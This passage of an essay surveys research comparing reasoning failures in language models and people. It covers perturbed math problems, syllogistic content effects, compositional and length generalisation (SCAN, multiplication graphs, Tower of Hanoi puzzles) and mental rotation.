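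*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes a later set of problems that pairs ordinary sums with sums in the same other bases. Still, no one seems to have published a re-run of the original test on the leading models of 2026. Reasoning models can write out every carry, so the gap has probably shrunk, but this is a guess based on the cipher results.

### School problems with new numbers

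The best-known experiment with matched variants is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and turned them into templates whose names and numbers could change. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, then ran the tests on about 25 models.

A second test, GSM-NoOp, added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

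| Model (2024) | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Smaller models generally lost more accuracy when the numbers changed, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65 percentage points when the problems included the extra sentence. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

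The results for new names and numbers are much weaker evidence for this than they may seem. One of the paper's main arguments was that scores varied between the 50 tests. The best and worst scores of one model, Gemma 2 9B, were more than 12 points apart. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

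or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The true figure is somewhat lower if some problems are always easy for the model, but a spread of 12 points is no sign of brittleness.

The average drops are also hard to interpret for the best models. A score of 96% on 100 original problems is uncertain by about 2 points either way (one standard error), so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could easily be chance. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped. Small drops across many models would be stronger evidence if the models had not all answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, for example because their numbers were smaller, all the models would tend to score lower on the variants.

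The irrelevant sentence had effects far too large to be due to chance, but how to interpret them is less clear. A reader who assumes that every detail in a school problem is there for a reason might decide that small kiwis don't count. The standard prompt probably encouraged this assumption, since its eight solved problems contained no misleading details. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have misunderstood the question and reasoned from there. That is still a failure, because the model should have noticed that small kiwis count towards the total, but it differs from copying a memorised solution.

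Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, the mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble asked primary school pupils how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. The pupils were young, though, and nobody seems to have given GSM-NoOp to a large group of adults.

By late 2024, changing the numbers had almost no effect on the best model in this test, but adding an irrelevant sentence still caused large drops in accuracy. No one seems to have published a re-run of the irrelevant-sentence test on the leading models of 2026. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists distracting information among the things that disrupt models' reasoning, but cites a 2023 study for this.

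### Logic and belief

People's reasoning also depends on familiarity. Consider this argument: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, as we can see by replacing "roses" with "dogs". In *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. Across three experiments, people accepted:

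| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| The conclusion doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

People were therefore more likely to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion than a valid argument with an unbelievable one. Logic still mattered, since within each column they accepted the valid arguments more often than the invalid ones.

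Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models the same three kinds of problem: simple inferences between sentences, arguments like the one about roses, and the Wason selection task. In the Wason task, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 could break the rule, but many people choose D and 3. The problem becomes much easier with a familiar rule, such as that people drinking beer must be over 18. Almost everyone sees that you need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

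Both the people and the models, which included Chinchilla and PaLM 2, reasoned more accurately when the logic agreed with their existing beliefs. The effect was small for the simple inferences, where both did well, and clearer on the other two tasks. These models are now old, so we can't infer from this result how large the effect is in a current reasoning model.

Song and colleagues suggest several causes of biases like this in models. Models learn to predict human text, which contains people's reasoning errors. Later training can make the biases worse if the people rating the model's answers share them. A model that reasons better about familiar content may have learned to do so from people, but it might also have developed the bias independently, because it has more relevant information to use when the content is familiar.

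People are also brittle, by the definition used for models, because they struggle when the same puzzle is presented differently. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) gave people several versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. Some versions replaced the rings and pegs with monsters holding globes. The hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, even though the legal moves corresponded exactly.

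### Is human reasoning pattern-matching too?

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people normally reason about everyday events by matching the whole situation, including its irrelevant details, to patterns they know. The usual alternative explanation is that people use a "world model", an internal representation of how things work that stays the same whichever objects are involved. Someone who uses a world model to work out that a city to the north is still to the north after they turn around should do equally well if the city is replaced with a painting.

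In one study, researchers tested 142 people online and 46 models on 433 short scenarios, each with two possible answers. People got 71% right. On north-south questions, they were right 64% of the time about distant things like cities and 58% about nearby things like paintings. Other differences were far larger. In one scenario, a drink or a dish is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the item gets warmer or colder. When the item was coffee, 79% of people correctly chose colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

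Inattention alone doesn't explain these mistakes. In a second group, people who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, and some wrote justifications for the wrong answer. The models did worse on the same kinds of question as people. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, matched people most closely, and its results had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across the 22 combinations of category and question format.

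The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, which move information between tokens. They measured how each head affected the answer when they changed a relevant detail, such as "north" to "south", or an irrelevant one, such as "painting" to "mountain". Switching off the heads that responded mostly to irrelevant content made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded mostly to the relevant relation had less effect than switching off random heads.

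This is good evidence that irrelevant content drives the resemblance between these models and people. It's weaker evidence about how people think, because the intervention was on models, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The content-sensitive heads also tended to be in earlier layers, and the randomly chosen heads weren't matched for layer. Damaging early layers could disturb all later processing, so part of the effect may be unrelated to content.

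I think the stew result also has a simpler explanation. Details in stories are usually there for a reason, so a person who reads about stew and then a stove may assume that Ali is heating the stew. The answer choices didn't include "can't tell". Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, so they asked for the more likely answer. They could reply that assuming a familiar story is itself pattern-matching, which seems fair. But assuming that the stew matters would be a more sensible mistake, and a similar excuse could be made for the models that subtracted the small kiwis.

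Their account makes several predictions:

- Knowing a rule won't guarantee that people apply it. In earlier work by Lupyan, people who could state what makes a number even still often mistook 798 for odd.
- Irrelevant changes can help as well as hurt, depending on which familiar situation they bring to mind.
- People will find formal logic and arithmetic hard without diagrams, pen and paper or learned procedures, and training in these won't carry over much to everyday problems.

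The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above people. Their answers resembled people's less because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan think these models probably still match patterns, but have learned to choose more suitable ones. They couldn't examine the models' internals to check. A world model would also explain the high scores, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. The results also don't show that people lack world models. The researchers point out that the same person who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the error.

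### Sotala's list of surprising failures

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala (2025) argues that models fail at things that should be easy given everything else they can do. This sceptical view doesn't depend on people being perfect. His examples include a sliding puzzle, tic-tac-toe, instructions to ask one question at a time, and consistency in fiction. In one story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, and Claude later had her touch the item in her pocket. In another, a young character in a world of very old people kept having "centuries" of experience.

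Sotala thinks models apply a stock pattern without noticing how the situation differs. He accepts that training could easily fix any of these failures, so a later model that passes every item would not change his mind. He thinks it matters more that all the existing training didn't already generalise to them.

The sliding puzzle has six named pieces and three empty squares on a 3-by-3 grid, and the task is to reach a target arrangement in the fewest moves. The pieces start 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, so any solution takes at least 15 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, despite claiming to have checked its answer. When Sotala instead began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude described a suitable algorithm. Then, given the same puzzle, it wrote a program and found a 15-move solution.

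Readers of the post tried the examples on other models:

| Example | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | o1 and o3 | Solved it by writing and running a search program |
| Sliding puzzle | o4-mini-high | Gave a valid 15-move solution, possibly using code |
| Sliding puzzle | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Described a search without running it and answered 23 |
| Tic-tac-toe | GPT-5 without extended reasoning | Still lost in the usual way |
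| Tic-tac-toe | GPT-5 with extended reasoning | Blocked the usual trap and won |

These are mostly single attempts by different people, but they suggest that reasoning and access to code fixed much of the problem on the two puzzles. Running a search program is a fair way to solve the puzzle, though it doesn't show that the model can keep track of the pieces itself. There is less evidence about the fiction examples, which have no answer for a program to check. Sotala also added a newer failure, in which Claude Opus 4 reported that a coach's messages broke a 10-sentence limit because they were under 10 sentences long.

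One reader attempted the sliding puzzle using only text, as a model would. He tried to move a piece into an occupied square, forgot a move he had made, and confused the current position with the target. He noticed each mistake, redrew the grid and eventually found a 15-move solution. So losing track of the pieces is a normal human error too, but unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he caught his errors, as newer reasoning models increasingly do.

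During the discussion, Sotala lowered his probability that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture from 70% to at most 30%, after considering how a model might learn to question its own first answer. He still predicts that models will continue to show puzzling failures on important tasks that developers haven't trained them for. This is hard to test with a list of known failures, because people search for failures and rarely record the easy questions that models get right. A better test would be to choose a set of new tasks in advance, give them to both people and models, and count all the results.

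## New combinations and longer problems

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow an instruction to dax twice, or to sing and then dax. Compositional generalisation is this ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Length generalisation is the ability to solve longer instances of a problem than any in the training data.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a leading language model's training data, so most controlled evidence comes from small networks that researchers trained on invented languages and puzzles.

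### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people's abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and vice versa. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that a theory of the mind has to explain it.

If a system works with symbols, it is easy to explain why it can represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary". It represents the sentence as a relation with two slots, $L(\text{John}, \text{Mary})$, so it can represent the reverse by swapping the names. A neural network doesn't have to store the sentence in parts, so this explanation may not apply to it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the problem with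 an imaginary language of only four sentences. A speaker could memorize all four, but that would not explain why every speaker knows exactly those four, since a speaker could just as well memorize only three.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbol system, as a brain might. They objected that nothing about networks in general leads us to expect systematic behaviour. Most later experiments test whether networks behave systematically, which is easier to measure. Researchers train a network on the parts and some of their combinations, then test it on the combinations they held back.

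### Learning to "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. SCAN contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left and jump, and "jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks, a common design for translation at the time, and varied which commands they left out of the training data.

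| Left out of training | Best accuracy on the missing commands |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the training data contained the target command only by itself, but contained other verbs, such as "walk", in every kind of combination. The results differ because the left-turn action also appears in other commands, such as "walk left", so the network could learn how to combine it with other actions, while the jump action appeared only by itself.

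Despite the success with "turn left", one network failed on "jump right and turn left", even though it correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice". Someone who had learned what the words mean would be unlikely to make that mistake.

The training data fit both the rule that "jump" combines like "walk" and the rule that "jump" only appears alone. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that a network that adopts the second rule has found a real pattern in its data. The paper's own network, which processes word order and word meaning separately, did substantially better. Lake and Baroni's network also improved when they added combined "jump" commands to its training data. With 8 added, its accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Their network could learn how "jump" combines, but it needed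 many examples, while a person would probably need none.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questions whether SCAN is the right test, arguing that success on it does not necessarily require strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested a network on new arrangements of words it had already seen in other combinations, and found considerable generalisation in some cases. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones, but their errors still followed no clear rule.

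### People and a network learn the same language

The early SCAN papers mostly assumed that people would find such tasks easy. Lake and Baroni (2023) tested this assumption in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. People recruited online learned a small invented language whose words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one.

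| Instruction | What the function words do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | "fep" repeats the colour before it three times | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | "kiki" swaps the two sides | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | "blicket" applies first, then "kiki" | blue green red green |

The participants saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then responded to 10 new instructions. The 25 people in the analysis were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. In about a quarter of their errors, they turned each word into a single circle, as if every word were a colour. These scores leave out people who missed attention checks, as well as answers from people who had not reproduced the examples, so a random group would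 probably do worse.

Lake and Baroni compared people with a small transformer of 1.4 million weights, which they trained by meta-learning, or learning how to learn. They trained it on 100,000 small languages, each with its own word meanings and rules, so the network could not succeed by memorising what "dax" meant. Every input contained a set of examples and a question. They fixed the network's weights before testing it on the language that people had learned.

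The best of these networks got every question right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% on longer outputs. The training answers deliberately included human-like errors at about the human rate, which makes the closeness to the human scores less remarkable. It is more impressive that an ordinary transformer could learn the task at all. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* reports that networks trained on many tasks could also handle unseen combinations of colours and animals. Like people, they did better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed up.

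Meta-learning also solved the "jump" test, with an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. But the network still failed on every SCAN command that needed a longer action sequence than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, and that meta-learning alone won't enable a standard network to handle tasks unlike them.

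### Small changes to the 2023 test

Goodale and Mascarenhas looked for that boundary. They took the most systematic of the published networks, kept its examples, and asked it 100 different randomly generated questions from the same language. They tried each question with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the questions correctly every time and 25 incorrectly every time.

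One question the network often got wrong amounts to "green surround red, after red thrice". The correct answer is red red red, then green red green. The network gave it for 46% of the assignments, or 64% when the examples came in a shuffled order. Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with a nearly identical question from the original study, "red surround red, after red thrice", which the network handled. The original question may have been too easy to reveal the fault, because its answer is six red circles and a network that confused the order would still get it right.

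Two other changes are harder to explain away:

- **Colours.** On the same difficult question, the network was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green, but only 16% when it meant yellow. The choice of colour should make no difference.
- **Repetitions.** The practice languages only had rules that produced between 2 and 8 circles. The network couldn't learn a word meaning "repeat nine times", or even one meaning "repeat once". When the researchers trained a new network without any rules of length 4, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times" either, despite having practised with shorter and longer rules.

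The network seems to have learned to handle each length separately. The problem is not that the outputs are long, because the missing length, 4, is in the middle of the training range.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their 100 new random questions. People got about a fifth of the original questions wrong, so they would presumably get some of the new ones wrong too. Without a human baseline, the 51% figure can't be counted as a gap between people and AI systems. It is much harder to believe that people who understood "three times" and "five times" couldn't learn "four times".

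They also object that perfect behaviour would not answer the 1988 argument, because it would not explain why a mind is systematic. Such an explanation could be useful even to a developer who only wants a reliable product, because it could give them a reason to expect success on combinations that nobody has tested.

### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for a similar weakness in large language models. They used multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of picking numbers from a list. They represented each calculation as a computation graph, in which every intermediate value is a point with arrows from the values needed to compute it. Multiplying 7 by 49 gives the following points:

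| Value | Computed from |
|---|---|
| 63 | 7 × 9 |
| 3 (the last digit) | 63 |
| 6 (the carry) | 63 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 |
| 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 343 | 34 followed by 3 |

The longest path in this graph goes from 63 to the carry, then to 34 and 343, so the graph has a depth of four. Larger numbers give deeper and wider graphs. A language model can't write a graph directly, so it has to write the values in sequence, each after the values it depends on.

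Two models from 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4, correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% and 59% of the time. Accuracy was close to perfect on the smallest problems and fell to nearly zero on the largest, which had up to five digits in each number. The researchers compare this with people who have learned the method at school, but did not test any people.

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to test whether the models just needed more training. GPT-3 became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps gave the same pattern, as did training for much longer, at a cost of $90,000 for the two runs.

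When the models multiplied two numbers, they often got the first and last digits of the answer right even when the middle digits were wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so the models probably used these patterns instead of carrying out the whole calculation.

### What the matching subgraphs prove

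A subgraph is a piece of a computation graph. For example, the graph for 7 × 49 is a subgraph of the one for 27 × 49. For each value in a model's working, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the complete calculation leading to it had appeared in the training data. These calculations had appeared much more often for problems the model got right. The researchers concluded that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to "linearized subgraph matching", meaning they recall familiar pieces of calculation and write them out in a line.

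The correlation is good evidence that practice on the pieces is associated with success, but weaker evidence that the model only matches pieces. A learner with a general but unreliable method would also do better on pieces it had practised often, as people do with their times tables.

Part of the correlation may also come from the researchers' decision to count subgraphs in the graph that the model wrote, including its mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 64, no correct training example contains that step, so that step and everything that follows from it count as never seen. Wrong answers would then tend to have unfamiliar subgraphs even if familiarity had no effect on accuracy. Counting subgraphs of the correct graph would avoid this problem. A stronger test would remove particular subgraphs from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it fails exactly where those subgraphs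 are needed.

Dziri and colleagues also found that most wrong values were correctly computed from earlier wrong values. They took this as a sign that models can perform single steps but cannot combine them. However, one early mistake spoils every value that depends on it, so we would expect this even from a model that combines steps well. A more telling result is that 82.3% of the correct answers to problems of one size that the model had not practised came with at least one error in the working, so those answers can't have come entirely from the written steps.

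Later work showed that the failure isn't built into transformers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model than GPT-3, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it with written steps, then gradually removed those steps. But the model had practised on numbers of that size, so this doesn't show that it could multiply longer ones.

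### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

Some tasks are much easier than others to extend to longer inputs. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 500. They grouped the tasks by how much memory a simple machine would need to solve them.

One task was to say whether a string contains an even number of b's. A person can do this for a string of any length by remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. Recurrent networks, which also update a memory after every symbol, solved the task. Transformers did little better than guessing on the longer strings, since they have no such running memory unless they write it down. Reversing a string needs a memory that grows with the string's length. Only networks with an added stack or tape for storing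 symbols reliably solved tasks like this.

These categories don't fully predict what transformers will do. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a different account, based on a small programming language whose instructions match operations that a transformer can easily carry out. They conjectured that a transformer will tend to succeed on inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short program in this language solves the task at every length.

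Suppose, for example, that a model has to copy the letters K, R, B, T and has written K and R so far. It can find R in the original and write the letter that follows it, B. This rule works for a list of any length, as long as no letter appears twice. In K, R, B, R, T, R is followed by B in one place and T in another, so the model also has to keep track of its position. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers could copy lists longer than those they were trained on when every symbol was different, but not when symbols repeated.

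The same idea suggests how to make a hard task easier. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit, and the model has to work out which digits line up. Zhou and colleagues improved performance on longer sums by writing the digits in reverse and marking which ones line up. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish and colleagues, 2024) added a signal to each digit for its place in the number. Models trained this way on sums of up to 20 digits reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

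When a transformer fails on a longer sum, the cause may be how it represents the positions of digits rather than an inability to add. Markers that show each digit's position can help, much as writing numbers in columns helps people. But a developer had to choose these markers with addition in mind, and they won't necessarily help with another task.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

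In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how reasoning models handle longer problems. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves discs one at a time between three pegs, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

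The researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with similar models that did not write long chains of thought. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As they approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were still under their length limit. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

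*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with the model Claude Opus, made two main objections. The first was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke and said it contained mistakes, but this objection is easy to check because the models could write up to 64,000 tokens and a move takes perhaps 10.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them |
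|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

A complete list of moves for about 13 or more discs wouldn't fit within the models' output limit. But their accuracy had already fallen to zero with 10 discs, where the list takes up less than a sixth of the space. The models also needed room for their reasoning, and some cut the list short because of its length. The limit explains the failures on the largest puzzles but probably not the collapse at 10 discs. A small chance of error on each move would matter more. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would get all 1,023 moves for 10 discs right only 36% of the time.

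The other objection was correct. The study counted failures on river-crossing puzzles against the models even when the puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom, and a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across. But the models also failed on solvable versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossings that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would mean the model failed partly because they were unfamiliar.

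*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on both puzzles. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 discs, even when they worked through it a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer wasn't a problem. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The results therefore supported the original paper on the Tower of Hanoi and its critics on river crossings.

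### The same puzzles with tools

Lawsen also asked models to write a program to print the solution for 15 discs, and they did this well. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) tested tools more thoroughly and found that reasoning models with access to Python or an external notepad outperformed ordinary models at every level of difficulty. A program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs is a very general answer, but it's also a well-known textbook program, so a model may have remembered it rather than worked it out.

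Meyerson and colleagues took another approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the puzzle with 20 discs without a mistake. Each call to the model included only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The software queried the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once the model had given it sufficiently more often than any other.

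This is strong evidence that the collapse at 10 discs does not limit what a system built around a language model can do. It is weaker evidence about the model's own ability to manage a long problem, because the software kept track of the position and divided the work. People with a physical puzzle have similar help, since the discs stay where they put them.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. No one seems to have published comparable results for the leading 2026 models on all four puzzles, with and without code, so the puzzle sizes at which the 2025 models failed may not be current limits.

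### Two experiments on chains of steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested their hypothesis in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small transformers to alter short strings of letters. One operation was the rot-13 cipher, and the other moved each letter one position along the string, with the last letter moving to the front. Applying rot-13 to STAY gives FGNL, and moving those letters along gives LFGN.

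The models were perfect on sequences of operations from their training, but accuracy fell to 0.01% on a new combination of the same two operations. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training. Training on a very small number of new examples quickly restored accuracy on the new combinations. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

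Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, got nearly the opposite result, also with small transformers trained from scratch. Their training texts contained fragments of a longer chain of facts, such as "B is always A plus 1" or "C is always B plus 2". Unrelated letters with random values separated the facts. At test time, the models had to work through the whole chain, which had never appeared in one piece in the training texts.

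Without an example in the prompt, the models almost always failed. They could calculate each value but couldn't predict which letter came next. They did much better when the prompt included a worked example with different numbers, and their accuracy approached 100% if the training fragments were at least 0.3 times as long as the full chain, such as fragments of 3 for a chain of 10. A transformer with two layers and two attention heads could do the task, but one with a single layer and a single head got only 2.2% of chains right.

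The models showed real compositional generalisation, because they had to carry new values through a sequence of facts that they had seen only in fragments. But the worked example showed them the order of the whole chain, which a scientist combining results from two papers usually has to work out without such an example.

The two studies are compatible because both used narrow artificial tasks and neither directly measures what a large language model does. Zhao's models learned from very few combinations of two operations, so treating the operations as separate parts would have helped little in training. Yin and Wang's models saw many different fragments in varying contexts, so memorizing whole sequences would have worked poorly.

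### More varied data and more general rules

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data. Their networks saw three tokens in a pattern such as ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of another set, and had to add the third token that followed the same pattern. For example, the answer is "pen" after "cat dog cat, pen cup" and "cup" after "cat dog dog, pen cup".

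A network could solve this by learning about particular tokens, or by representing the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them, much as the symbolic account requires. To test which it did, the researchers changed the network's internal signals at the third token from the average for one pattern to the average for the other. If the network then gave the answer for the other pattern, it was using a representation of the rule that didn't depend on the tokens. The flip rate is how often the answer changed in this way.

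| Different tokens in training | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The researchers measured these rates when the networks first reached 95% accuracy. With 100 tokens and two rules, the network answered ordinary test questions well but had barely any of the symbol-like mechanism, which a test score would not have shown.

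In a harder test, the researchers trained some networks on data in which half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, then tested them with these roles reversed. Networks trained on 100 tokens failed, while those with much larger vocabularies still did well. Memorizing that "cat" is always an A is a useful shortcut when there are few tokens, but with thousands, learning the rule is probably easier. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the mechanism eventually, if training continued long after their scores had stopped improving.

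The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed suited to handling symbols, and also trained a plain network without attention. All of these networks developed high flip rates, although the plain network took about twice as long to learn the task.

This is probably the best reply so far to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation. It explains why a network would learn to treat a role and its filler separately, and when it won't. But more variety in training doesn't always help. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the 2023 network with every repetition length equally common, it became worse at generalising. Li and Webb also used small models with very simple rules, and these models reproduced only some of the mechanisms researchers have found in large language models.

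### A made-up verb in the passive

In natural language, a new word usually comes with a meaning, which helps people and models guess how to use it. Wilson and Frank (2026) tried to remove that help in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*. They taught people and models the invented verb "blorked" in active sentences, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", and tested them on passive ones, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

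The participants had to learn which nouns could go before and after a made-up verb, "blork". In one experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that matches no existing English verb. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, which is a bit like "house" or "shelter". Each experiment's analysis included 40 people, who placed nouns about as accurately in the passive as in the active. They had evidently worked out that whatever comes first in the active comes after "by" in the passive, without needing to know what the verb meant.

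The language models included BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 2.8B. In both experiments, every model did worse on the passive. A third experiment tested only models and used sentences in which people blork drinks, so that the verb resembled "sip" or "drink". BERT then did about equally well on both forms, and Llama did better on the passive. GPT-2 and Pythia still did worse on it. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models extend a new verb mainly by its resemblance to verbs they have already learned.

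The human result describes successful learners, so it is a little less general than it seems. The analysis excluded 16 of 56 people in one experiment and 22 of 62 in the other, mostly for not learning the active sentences well enough. Excluding them seems reasonable, since nobody can extend a pattern they haven't learned.

The models are also small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion weights. They learned "blorked" through changes to their weights, whereas a chatbot would normally be given a new word in its prompt. Yin and Wang's models needed an example in the prompt before they could connect what they had learned, so a larger model that is given "blorked" in its prompt might well get the passive right.

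## Spatial reasoning in people and models

Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, how they fit together and how they would look from another position. Most tests in the last section used words and symbols, which a language model can copy into its chain of thought, but what a pile of boxes looks like from behind is much harder to write down. People do better than models on many spatial tests, though they also make plenty of mistakes, and the gap varies widely from test to test.

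### Mental rotation and cognitive maps

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of drawings of objects, each made of ten cubes joined into a bent arm. Half the pairs showed the same object from different angles, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image. When the objects matched, the time people took to say so rose in a straight line with the angle between them, from about one second at 0° to more than four seconds at 180°.

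A computer program wouldn't normally slow down like this. To turn a point $(x, y)$ by an angle $\theta$, it calculates

$$x' = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

A quarter turn moves the point (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and calculating a 20° turn takes the same amount of arithmetic. People take longer to compare two objects when the angle between them is larger, which suggests that they mentally pass through the angles in between, or at least do something that takes longer for larger angles. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter (1976) recorded eye movements during this task. People looked back and forth between the two objects more often when the angle was larger, so they may compare the objects a piece at a time.

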